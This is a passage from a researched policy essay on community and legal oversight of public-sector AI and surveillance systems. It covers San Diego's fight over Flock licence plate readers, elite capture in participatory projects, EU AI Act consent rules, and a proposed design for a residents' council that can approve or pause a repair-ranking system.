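In 2023 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's main complaint was that it lacked information. Hofer's *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023) reports that the board sent the police 111 questions and that they replied they did not have to answer all of them. All six board members present voted to adopt the draft *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, which told the council that police had not supplied information the ordinance required (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2023). OB Rag, a local blog, reported the council's votes that August in *Majority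 of City Council Approves Police Surveillance Tools* (2023).

San Diego's police also used an exception for emergencies. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024), they cited exigent circumstances in July 2024 to deploy cameras at 14 locations before the Pride festival and nine before Comic-Con. The police may have known of a particular threat, but crowds at events scheduled long in advance are not an emergency in the usual sense.

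By November 2025 the board had more information and made more detailed demands. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) asked for:

- a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy and shared no data without permission
- regular reviews of Flock's security by a qualified person
- a full summary of the public's complaints, with a reply to each concern
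- a written division of duties between the police and the city's technology department

The board wanted Flock's statement because, it said, the city had no practical way to check for itself whether outsiders had seen the data. The board also asked the police to put their results in context. The readers had assisted in 11 homicide cases, for example, but the police report did not give the total number of homicides.

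A council committee unanimously set the advice aside, and the full council kept the readers. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests. Police also pointed to a 20% fall in vehicle thefts between 2023 and 2024, but the readers had been running for only part of 2024, and thefts could have fallen without them. The police figures do show that the readers were used heavily, and every council member accepted that they were effective to some degree.

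### Why San Diego's council changed its mind

The board repeated its advice in April 2026. By then, reporters had found that the police had bought another Flock product in the same month as the council's vote. The product, Flock Nova, combines police data from sources including plate readers and emergency calls. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that the city told neither the board nor the council because it considered the software exempt under amendments passed in 2024. Police argued that the software only analysed data from technology the city had already approved, and said they were not using it. The board's chair did not dispute the exemption but wanted the board involved before the city made such decisions.

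Any law that covers only listed kinds of technology has this weakness. Software that combines several approved databases can reveal things about people that no single database reveals, even if it collects no new data.

In October 2026 one council member withdrew his support for Flock's license plate readers, and a committee voted to end the contract. Then it emerged that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more members changed sides, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). All three had voted for the readers in 2025. With the three who had voted against, they made up six of the nine council members, enough to override a veto, and the mayor announced that he wouldn't issue one.

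The police maintained that the search was allowed because investigating alleged misconduct was an authorised use. The policy limited searches to "official law enforcement purposes", which can arguably include an internal investigation. If the police were right, the policy was far looser than the council had understood.

On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end police use of the readers, and 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras. By noon the next day, officers had lost access, except for two administrators shutting down the system. Data police had already saved as evidence will remain, and the rest will be deleted. The city will remove the cameras by 1 February 2027, according to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

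How much the board contributed is unclear. Its advice had failed twice, and the last council members to change sides cited police misuse, not the board's list of demands. Fears about federal immigration enforcement had also grown, and other cities were dropping Flock. But the ordinance made the council vote on the technology every year, so when opinion changed, opponents already had a vote scheduled, which the council president moved forward from December. Without the annual review, they would first have had to persuade the council to reopen the question.

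Oakland's commission and San Diego's board both advised against Flock in the autumn of 2025, and both city councils overruled them in December. Only San Diego reversed its decision within a year. The two cities have similar laws, so the misuse case probably made the difference.

The hearings don't prove what most residents wanted, because people who are angry about surveillance have more reason to spend an evening at city hall than people who mildly favour it. In San Diego in 2025, hundreds of people spoke, mostly against the licence plate readers.

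### Other cities in 2026

Some cities kept their licence plate readers but limited them. In March 2026, San Jose's council voted unanimously to scale back parts of its programme, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Nearby Mountain View instead ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access its camera data without the police department's knowledge, according to Gokhale's *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

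In November 2026, councillors in Somerville, near Boston, introduced a draft AI ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, according to *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026). Banning these uses outright would mean residents did not have to fight each product separately. The ordinance was still a draft then, so it is not yet evidence that such a rule works.

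### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that demands not to use a system get lost in official records, a problem they call the *legibility trap*. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for those records in contracts, review templates and report forms before anyone speaks. The demands can therefore disappear even when nobody acts in bad faith.

San Diego's records partly support the claim. The police department's annual report had to describe the public's concerns, but the board found that it didn't fully summarise them or properly answer them. An official who read only that report could have missed how strongly people objected.

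The board's own records kept those objections. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) list dozens of comments, many of them flat demands to get rid of Flock. One likely reason is that the city's code requires the board to consider each year whether a technology should "continue, cease, or be modified", so stopping was already one of the categories. This fits Pandey and Saxena's theory that the categories determine what survives. But it also means that keeping records doesn't inevitably lead to the trap. A city can avoid part of it by making "stop" one of the categories and having someone other than the operator record the objections.

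Even so, the board asked the council for less than the speakers had wanted. Speakers wanted the cameras removed, while the board wanted them turned off until police completed a list of tasks. An earlier draft, also titled *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), advised the council to approve the readers if police made the changes. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), members unanimously adopted the stronger wording after "significant discussion and amendments". Both versions would have let police keep the readers if they completed the required paperwork.

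Amsterdam is harder to explain with the trap, because the city did drop the system. But it acted on error rates, not on the recipients' objection. A supporter of the theory could say that the city responded only to evidence in a form it already used. A critic could reply that the error rates measured exactly what underlay the recipients' objection, the worry that the model would treat people unfairly.

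The evidence for the trap is also thin. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. Both coded every document and settled their differences by discussion, but they didn't report how often they had disagreed. Because they picked their cases by hand, their study can't show how common the trap is.

A further problem with their Detroit example is that their source for the hearing is a local radio station's report, not the council's minutes. They argue that the official record weakened Petty's testimony, but the station's report preserved what she said. How the city's own files recorded her words is still an open question.

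Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a well-designed participation process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case. None of the five cases here is one either, because a law or a court was involved wherever people had much influence. Such a case would show that participation can work without legal power, but it would not test the claim that records lose certain demands. To test that, researchers could compare recordings of public meetings with the official summaries and list the demands that are missing. San Diego and Oakland would be good places to start, since San Diego's board posts recordings of its meetings and both cities publish minutes.

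### Which cases changed an objective?

| Case | Did the system stop? | Did its objective change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny County | No | Not at the families' request |
| Amsterdam | Yes, after the pilot | Developers changed the training, but not because recipients asked |
| Detroit | No | Yes, a match alone can no longer justify an arrest |
| Oakland | Facial recognition stopped, but plate readers did not | Probably, through new limits on sharing plate data |
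| San Diego | Yes, in 2020 and again in 2026 | No, the council ended the system instead of revising it |

The changes people won in Detroit and Oakland all restricted how police use a system. Affected people did not choose a new target or new weights in any of the five cases. This is partly because a plate reader's target is the correct plate number, so people argue about how the result is used. In child welfare and benefit fraud, people do dispute the target, but those affected could only give advice or had no formal role.

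Stopping a system also takes less knowledge than changing it. San Diego's council could end police access in one evening without learning how Flock's software worked. German works councils can bargain over the terms on which an employer uses a tool, so they at least have a procedure for agreeing on a revised version. The American ordinances mostly lead to a vote on whether to allow the technology.

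Unlike a city that stops ranking damaged homes, San Diego's council did not need to design a fallback, because police could also go back to investigating crimes as they had before 2024.

A shutdown may not last, either. San Diego's first camera network was shut off in 2020, and the council approved a second one three years later.

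## Who captures these arrangements, and what limits capture?

Most of the boards and coalitions in these cases had too little power to be worth taking over. A residents' council that decided who gets repair money would be a more tempting target for *capture*, in which a narrow interest, such as local elites, the operator or a vendor, gains control of a shared arrangement. Landlords could win most of the council's seats. The housing department could choose members who tend to agree with it, or the software company could be the only party able to explain the ranking. Unpaid residents might stop coming, leaving the decisions to building contractors and others who attend as part of their jobs.

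### When local elites take the seats

In *Localizing Development*, the World Bank economists Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory projects and local government. Participants were more often men, and tended to be wealthier, better educated, better connected and of higher social status than people who stayed away. Poor people often gained less from the projects because spending usually followed elites' preferences. Capture tended to be worse in remote, poor or very unequal places. A large grant can itself attract better-off people, which is a particular worry for a repair fund.

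A 2024 synthesis of 124 cases from small-scale fisheries found that women often had little or no role in management. Of the 75 cases that described women's role, 22 gave them none and 39 a limited one, together 81%. Some groups met in the evening, when women were looking after children. In Solomon Islands, a discussion that excluded women ended with the closure of an area where mainly women had fished. A residents' council that meets at 7 p.m. could produce this kind of capture without anyone planning it.

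Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues surveyed almost 4,000 households in 400 Indonesian villages for *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019). They compared leaders and their relatives to other households with the same consumption. In three existing government programmes, the families of formal leaders (people in local government) were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits. The families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were about 6 points less likely to receive them.

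This favouritism did little to reduce the programmes' effect on poverty. The favoured families made up at most 15% of the population and were only 9% richer than everyone else, so most of the misdirected money went to people who were not much better off. Alatas and colleagues estimated that ending the favouritism would raise the programmes' welfare benefit by about 0.5%. Collecting better data and applying the government's formula properly would raise it by more than 20 times as much.

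The calculation would give a worse result where leaders are much richer than their neighbours. It also covers only who received benefits, not who shaped the rules. If landlords persuaded the residents' council to keep ranking homes by repair cost, they could direct much of the fund to large buildings without any landlord receiving special treatment.

An earlier version of *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) found that leaders gained when benefits were handed out, not when officials drew up the lists of recipients. A council that wins control of the weights should therefore also check who receives the benefits.

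### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were about to surface dirt roads with government grants of roughly $8,800 each. Every village elected a team to buy materials, hire workers and account for the money at public meetings. These usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite, out of about 2,500 adults. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested two ways to stop the teams from stealing:

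1. In some villages, government auditors promised to inspect the road, instead of the usual 4% chance of an audit. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting.
2. In some villages, the researchers sent out hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings. About half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team read out a summary at each meeting.

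Olken assigned the two checks at random and independently, so some villages had both and some had neither. Engineers then dug samples from each finished road, checked local prices and asked what workers had been paid. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

| Check on the project | Estimated effect on the share of money missing |
| --- | --- |
| Guaranteed audit | About 8 percentage points lower |
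| Invitations only | 2 to 3 points lower, which could be chance |
| Invitations and comment forms, handed out by neighbourhood heads | 1 to 4 points higher, which could be chance |
| Invitations and comment forms, handed out by schools | 5 to 9 points lower, with some estimates uncertain |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of capture. Schools distributed comment forms to a nearly random sample of villagers, while neighbourhood heads, who worked with the village government, appear to have given them to people who liked the project. Comments were more favourable where the heads handed out the forms, even though more money was missing there.

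Participation may also have looked weaker than it was because many villages expected an audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data. Missing money averaged 30% in villages with neither a guaranteed audit nor invitations handed out by schools, 19% in those with only the audit, 21% in those with only the school invitations, and 20% in those with both. People in audited villages were less likely to attend meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with the problems. This reanalysis splits the villages into small groups after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than Olken's main result.

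The reanalysis also seems to conflict with Rao's advice, in a World Bank press release (2012), that participation works best as a "sandwich", with supervision from above. But villages without a guaranteed audit still had district supervisors, a complaints office and a small chance of an audit. The reanalysis therefore suggests that heavy supervision can discourage participation, but it doesn't show that villagers could manage without any supervision.

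### When the operator picks the participants

Indonesia's neighbourhood heads influenced the verdict on the roads by deciding who received a form. AI developers usually have the same power. In 47 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, project leaders chose participants based on their own assumptions about people's backgrounds. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects found participants through relationships with a community, and none involved participants early on in discussing how participation should work.

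*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects. Researchers usually initiated recruitment, often by approaching organisations. Going through an organisation can reach people who would ignore a stranger's email, but its staff may then choose whom to introduce. Many projects left out details of how they had recruited people. Unless a project records whom it approached and who declined, outsiders can't tell whether it avoided its critics.

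Some developers never invite affected non-users to participate. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly recruited through a paid survey site. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Developers who expected to affect non-users were not detectably more likely to involve them. The survey can't establish industry-wide rates. Follow-up interviews suggest why participation rarely influences a system's objective. Nearly all ten interviewees said that their own managers or a client's managers had imposed the objective, and none described choosing it together with users or affected non-users.

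Control of the agenda can matter even when the right people attend. In an undated essay for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Bondre describes a project on job placement in Danish municipalities. Data scientists expected to build profiles of individual jobseekers, but caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked. A workshop about which facts to include in the profiles would have missed that problem.

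Even a well-meaning organiser can steer people. Mansuri and Rao found only a few studies of the facilitators who run community meetings, but in these, facilitators strongly influenced the preferences people stated. Participants often said what they thought the facilitators wanted to hear. If housing department staff explained the ranking and then asked residents what they wanted, the answers could partly reflect the explanation.

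### When only the vendor can explain the system

A vendor can influence a residents' council without holding a seat on it. If the council asks whether the software could rank homes by safety instead of cost, the company that sold it to the city will probably supply the answer. If the company says the change is difficult, it may be right, but the council has no way to tell. San Diego's privacy board had a similar problem with Flock's data sharing.

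Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, give a commercial reason for such problems. A software company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, while meaningful participation costs money in each new place. A company might therefore consult residents in its first city and sell the result to twenty others, whose officials could describe the product as community-designed. Companies may also refuse long partnerships to protect their intellectual property.

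General-purpose models make this harder still. Bondre notes that their developers build them to work almost everywhere and have little incentive to share control with any one community. If the flooded city's vendor built its ranking on such a model, it might be unable to change some of the model's behaviour.

Companies may still welcome participation because it improves what they sell. Birhane and colleagues recount that large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s. The products improved, but the method was very unlikely to give participants more power. These examples show how a vendor could capture a community body, though not how often vendors do so.

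### When volunteers give up

Olken's invitations cut the share of missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on the theft of materials, even though materials made up most of the cost. Ignorance probably does not explain the difference, since villagers seem to have known more about the theft of materials than about the theft of wages. A worker who challenged the accounts could get his own wages back, but he could use a better road even if someone else had checked the gravel, so he had less reason to check it himself. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

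A residents' council would face the same problem. Households would come to argue about their own homes, but few would spend their evenings learning how the software handles missing income records. An organiser in Detroit and volunteers in Oakland described how such work can exhaust people.

Organised interests can capture a process without excluding anyone, simply by continuing to take part. In the American kidney exercise, which was online and open to anyone, hospital staff far outnumbered patients. The staff had relevant knowledge and probably good intentions, but patients with failing kidneys had less energy to take part.

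### Participation washing

An operator that has captured a process can still cite it to defend a decision. The Utrecht modellers called this participation washing. Sloane and colleagues also apply the term to unpaid labour. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human may be unknowingly improving a company's image-recognition software.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that participants depend entirely on developers' goodwill if developers can decide whom to invite, which suggestions count and when to stop listening. The paper compares this to living under a kind dictator, who may treat people well but can stop at any time. Participation therefore lacks "teeth" as long as developers control its terms, even if they currently do everything participants ask.

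The paper also answers the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who objected in 2022 that participation is expensive, slow and sometimes leads to worse decisions. Himmelreich thought these drawbacks would be justified if AI coerced people in new ways, but he doubted that it did. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in areas such as medicine, finance and the courts. Their reply is convincing for a repair list or a fraud score, which people can't avoid without giving up help they need, but less so for software people can easily stop using.

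Participation can do some good even when it gives communities no binding power. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) acknowledges the risk of participation-washing but argues that people close to a system can spot harms its developers miss. It cites a community project that labelled badly organised records of police violence so that people could use them to hold the police to account. Denver's planners also changed their approach after consulting residents.

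Both sides can be right, because one asks whether participation improves a system and the other asks who controls it. If consultation leads an operator to stop its system from wrongly accusing claimants of fraud, those claimants benefit even if the operator was free to ignore them. But the operator could undo the improvement the next year, and it may cite the consultation to resist residents' demands for a vote.

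Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect participation-washing. Mansuri and Rao found that communities tend to be happier with decisions they took part in, even when taking part did not change the outcome. It would be more useful to publish what participants asked for, what changed as a result and whether they could have stopped the project.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Outside audits have the strongest experimental support here, but people adapted to them. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages, which suggests that some officials switched from theft to favouritism. Nearly 20% of the money was still missing, partly because auditors mostly found paperwork errors that could not prove a crime. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. An audit of the repair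 list could similarly miss problems if it checked only the software's accuracy and not its target.

Selection by lot would stop the department from handpicking the council. In the closest test, Olken distributed comment forms through schools, which reached a nearly random group of villagers and seems to have reduced theft. The test did not randomise who held power, though. The city should draw names from flooded households, including tenants, rather than the whole city. Some people will decline, probably including many with the least time, so a lottery also needs pay and childcare to work well.

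India reserves some village council seats and presidencies for women and disadvantaged groups. Mansuri and Rao report broadly positive results. Politicians paid more attention to those groups, and women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to run later for an unreserved one. At the time of their review, there was almost no evidence on whether quotas work in community projects outside elected government. A seat also doesn't guarantee influence. In many of the fisheries cases, women could attend meetings but had little effect on the result.

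Sloane and colleagues propose compensating people whose participation improves a system. The six-country trials of community monitoring paid local monitors, but the comparison communities had no programme, so the trials didn't isolate the effect of pay. Pay would probably help residents stay involved, but it won't keep them honest by itself. Members of the Indonesian road teams received a small fee, and money still disappeared. If the department can cancel the payments, it can also use that power to punish critics.

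Maas and Moreno Inglés propose that the law require an independent party, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to advise on whom to include and check that developers take those people's views into account. The paper does not test this idea, but German works councils already have a right to expert help when they assess AI. Because facilitators have influence, the adviser could become another route to capture, which is a reason to let the council choose its own adviser, with money the operator can't withdraw.

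The case for rotation rests more on reasoning, since none of the experiments above varied how long people served. Regular turnover spreads the work and makes it harder for one family or company to build a lasting hold on the council. But it also removes members just as they begin to understand the software, while the vendor's staff stay. Members who can't be re-elected also have less reason to fear angry voters, and the audit results suggest that this fear is useful. Overlapping terms, in which only a third of the members leave each year, would reduce the loss of knowledge.

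Publishing the reasons for decisions makes it harder to ignore people quietly. Maas and Moreno Inglés want developers to disclose the views they received and how they used them, and to let participants contest the result. Olken tested a simpler form of publicity by having villagers hear a summary of everyone's comments. The summaries made serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, about 70% more likely than in villages without invitations or forms, though such action still occurred at only about 3% of all meetings. The summaries did not increase the number of corruption problems discussed, so they may have worked by showing villagers that their neighbours agreed with them.

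These remedies address different problems, so a council would need several of them. A lottery can make the council more representative, but members would still need an expert to help them understand the software. If money is short, the city should probably start with selection by lot, pay for members and an adviser the council chooses, because published reasons and audits are of limited use if nobody has time to read them.

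### Is an operator safer on its own?

The risk of capture counts against a community body only if the operator would do better without one. Mansuri and Rao found a few studies that compared infrastructure projects built with community involvement to similar ones run by government departments. The community projects seemed better built and less corrupt. But they also had substantial outside supervision, so the studies don't show that unsupervised communities do better than government departments.

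Indonesia's larger cash programme allows a more direct comparison because it tried both a formula and community meetings. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that leaders' families gained an unfair advantage under either method, even where only local leaders attended the meeting. One possible reason is that the programme reached only the poorest households, and a village official cannot easily pass as one of them. In Niger, however, community selection was manipulated, so the safer choice depends on the place and the programme.

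Operators also have their own interests. When *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* asked AI practitioners why they involved people, 58% said they wanted to understand those people's needs and 41% wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. A vendor selling to the housing department succeeds if its system satisfies the department, even if flooded households would have chosen a different objective.

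A professional department may still resist local pressure better than a small council whose members live beside the people they rank. Its staff can lose their jobs for breaking conflict-of-interest rules. But those rules mostly cover personal gain, so they would not stop a manager from choosing a target because it is cheap to measure or because the vendor recommended it, and residents might never find out that anyone had made a choice.

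## What would make a community's decision bind an AI system?

If the flooded city's housing department ranked homes by repair cost, a residents' council could object, but in most places the department could keep using that ranking. The council's decision would be binding if the department had no legal authority to use an objective the council had rejected, and if someone outside the department could check which objective the software was using. Nobody seems to have tested both parts together on a public AI system, so any design has to combine parts that work elsewhere with untested proposals.

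### What the law requires now

Sources disagree about whether the EU's AI Act requires participation. The OECD opinion piece *To be truly participative* states that the Act "requires stakeholder involvement". Bondre, citing legal research from 2025, writes that the Act's provisions on risk management and rights impact assessments do not explicitly require it.

Bondre is right about impact assessments. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and how the body will handle complaints. The body must then notify a supervisory authority of the results, but it need not speak to anyone the system affects. In the Commission's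 text of *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, public bodies "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate".

A 2026 amendment left this unchanged. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), alters two paragraphs of Article 27, and both changes concern paperwork. A public body may now refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation making that assessment must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, which comes closer to requiring participation but is still only consultation.

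The AI Act also lets the operator judge when its assessment is out of date, so retraining a system does not automatically trigger a new one. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the duty to carry out an assessment will not apply until 2 December 2027, when the rules take effect for this group of high-risk systems, which includes many used in public services.

US federal guidance on AI covers federal agencies but not cities. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies must let the public submit feedback on these systems, use that feedback to inform their decisions, and offer human review and appeals. They must also safely stop using any system that fails the minimum requirements. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement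 that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

These duties apply only if the agency classifies a use as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't qualify. Outsiders may also struggle to find out which AI systems an agency uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the government's minimal transparency standards (*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

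Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult them through their own institutions to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. They must give this consent without coercion, before the decision is made, and knowing what they are agreeing to. An agency's plan to score Indigenous families could arguably count as such a measure. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and many governments interpret it as requiring them to seek consent, not as giving Indigenous peoples a veto. Some national laws go further. The Philippines' Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 requires consent for many projects on ancestral land and for access to some traditional knowledge.

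The flooded city's residents are not a people with their own government, so they could not rely on this right. They could still adopt its requirement that consent come first, which would mean showing a council the ranking system before the city signs the contract.

### Who counts, and where does the authority come from?

The city could define the affected people as everyone the system ranks. This definition is easy to check, but it leaves out tenants and families without a registered title, whom the system harms by never ranking them. A better definition would be everyone who was living in a damaged home on the day of the flood, though the department would have to spend time and money going door to door to find the tenants.

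The council's authority also needs a legal source, and the stronger ones are harder to obtain.

| Source | What it takes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in the vendor's contract | A decision by the department | Residents may be unable to enforce it, and it ends with the contract |
| City ordinance | A vote of the city council | A later vote can repeal it or add exceptions |
| State or national law | A majority in the legislature | It is slow, and one set of rules may suit some cities badly |
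| Treaty or constitution | Years of negotiation | Few communities can obtain one |

An ordinance is probably the realistic choice for one city. The vendor's contract should repeat the ordinance's terms so that the vendor has to cooperate, and the ordinance should let any affected person sue, as Oakland's does.

### Which decisions need consent?

A list, agreed in advance, of which changes need the council's approval avoids two problems. If the council had to approve every change, the department could overwhelm it with software patches to review. If it had to approve only "major" changes, the department would decide what counted as major.

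| Change | What the department must do |
| --- | --- |
| New target, weights, constraint, threshold, data source or use | Get the council's consent |
| Retrained model or vendor update | Rerun the council's tests, then get its consent |
| Security patch that leaves every test result the same | Tell the council afterwards |
| Emergency change | Tell the council the same day; the change lapses after 14 days without its consent |

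The 14-day limit is there because police in several American cities have stretched their emergency exceptions. It would limit how long the department could benefit from a false emergency, though it would not stop the department from declaring one.

The council also needs a deadline for responding to proposals, perhaps 30 days. If silence counted as consent, the department could get a long proposal through by sending it just before the holidays. Counting silence as refusal would let a council that had stopped meeting keep a bad objective in place for years, but that risk seems easier to manage, since the city can replace inactive members and send a deadlock to an arbitrator, as German employers and works councils do.

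### Information, money and appeals

The council needs to see results for all the homes, but publishing them would reveal who is disabled or short of money. Its adviser could read the full records under a duty of confidentiality and report results by street, income and type of tenancy, merging any group small enough to identify a family. The council would then depend heavily on its adviser, which is another reason to let the council choose who that is.

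The council need not cost much. Paying eleven members $30 an hour for six hours a month each would cost $23,760 a year. A part-time adviser at $60,000 would bring the total to about $84,000, or 0.4% of a $20 million repair fund. For a small programme, the same council could cost more than the software. The ordinance should fix the amount so that the department can't cut it.

A household also needs to be able to appeal its rank to someone who works for neither the department nor the council. Since the fund is fixed, the city would have to hold back some money for successful appeals, which would delay repairs to other homes. Appeals against the objective should be allowed only on narrower grounds, such as discrimination or a skipped procedure. Otherwise any household that disliked its rank could reopen the objective.

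### How can software enforce the decision?

The department first has to gather the objective in one place. It can then treat the objective as a numbered version that nobody may alter without approval:

1. Analysts put the target, weights, constraints and thresholds in one file, together with the trained model, if there is one.
2. A program computes a *fingerprint* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
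3. The council's adviser runs the version on past applications and shows the council which homes would move up or down.
4. If the council agrees, its members approve that fingerprint with digital keys. Requiring, say, six of eleven keys means that no single member can approve a version and one lost key does not block everything.
5. The ranking program checks for this approval before it starts, and stamps the version number on every ranking it produces.

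The fifth step is the weak point because the department or its vendor runs the computer and could remove the check. The city should therefore add a second check outside the department. For example, the city's finance office could refuse to pay for repairs from any list without an approved version number. An auditor could also rerun the approved version on a sample of applications and compare the results. These checks would still miss a change in how inspectors fill in the form, which could alter the ranking without altering the file.

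*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, by Rashid Mushkani, proposes a *participation ledger*, which gives each community contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, a permanent identifier. Developers link the contribution to the change they made in response and to a test they can rerun on later versions. For example, if participants noticed that an image generator kept leaving wheelchair-accessible paths out of its street designs, the developers would turn the complaint into a test consisting of a set of requests and a scoring guide. If an update failed that test, an authorised representative could issue a *capability voucher*, a formal request to pause the function until the developers had fixed it. The ledger can also record when a contributed test proves useful, so that the organisation can pay the contributors.

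Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban AI projects, including some of his own, against the ledger's requirements. No project fully explained which contributions led to which changes, and only one stated how it paid participants. This is good evidence that the records are missing, but not that the ledger would give communities more influence. Mushkani confirmed that sample entries fit the proposed format, but reports no use of the ledger in a working public service. A voucher binds only an organisation that has agreed to honour it. The ledger could also put people at risk, because a permanent record of complaints lets an operator identify its critics.

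### What happens after retraining or an update?

Retraining can change the ranking even if the settings stay the same. The council's tests should therefore include comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of past applications.

Suppose the fund covers 300 homes, and the retrained version replaces 12 of them. If all 12 dropped homes are rented and all 12 new ones are owner-occupied, the update has moved money from tenants to owners, even though the department might call a 4% change minor. The council should look at which homes changed as well as how many. It should also keep some test cases secret, because a vendor that knows every case could adjust the system to pass them without improving it elsewhere.

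The last approved version stays in use until the council approves the new one. This works for a model stored on the city's own computers but fails if the vendor can switch off the old version, so the contract should require the vendor to keep that version available long enough to resolve a dispute.

### Pausing the system without stopping repairs

Sometimes the approved version itself causes harm, for example by misreading missing income records. A few members could have the power to pause it for a week, with a vote of the full council needed for anything longer. This would make it easier to stop harm quickly but would also let a small group delay repairs for everyone, though the pause's automatic expiry would limit the delay.

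During a pause, the software should stop sending new names for payment, while crews finish repairs that the city has already approved. Staff would sort the remaining applications by hand, using a short form that the council has approved in advance. The city has to check that this is feasible. If 2,000 households are waiting and staff can sort 40 applications a day, a full manual ranking takes 50 working days. Staff could instead start with homes that lack heat or a sound roof and leave the rest until the software is back. They would also need to practise working without the software.

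### What if the city rents a general-purpose model?

Suppose the vendor uses another company's language model to read inspectors' notes. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues argue that training such models takes too much money and too large a scale for any community process to realistically take part. They see more room for communities to influence systems built on top of these models.

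| Part of the system | Can the city and its council change it? |
| --- | --- |
| Whether to use the model, and for which tasks | Yes |
| Instructions, such as "treat a missing record as unknown" | Yes, though the model may not always follow them |
| Thresholds and rules applied to the model's answers | Yes |
| Further training on local examples | Only if the supplier offers it |
| Which version of the model runs | Often, until the supplier retires it |
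| The original training data and method | No |

Further training is an incomplete solution because, as Bondre points out, the adapted model can inherit biases from the original. It is probably safer to use the rented model only to answer factual questions about each note, such as whether the roof leaks, and to rank the homes with a simple formula approved by the council. The council would then control the whole formula, and its adviser could compare the model's answers for a few hundred homes with those of people who read the same notes. Errors in reading the notes could still push some homes down the list, but people could find and count those errors.

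EU law will give some companies a right to information that the council would also need. Under the amended Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a company that supplies a model for use in someone else's high-risk system must set out in a written agreement what information and technical access it will provide. The agreement is between the companies, so residents benefit only if the city's own contract requires that the information be shared with them.

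### The Right to AI

Some researchers want communities to have this kind of authority as a right instead of negotiating for it city by city. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, build on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city together instead of leaving it to experts and markets. They give four arguments:

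- People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
- Systems trained on large datasets can overlook the values of minorities.
- If a few organisations control AI, they can narrow what everyone else comes to know and believe.
- AI depends on data that the public helped to produce.

The first argument fits the repair list best. The fourth is weaker in that case, because a household that has just moved to the city has as much at stake as one whose records were used to train the system. None of the four settles whether people should have a veto or only a guaranteed hearing, since both are ways of having a say.

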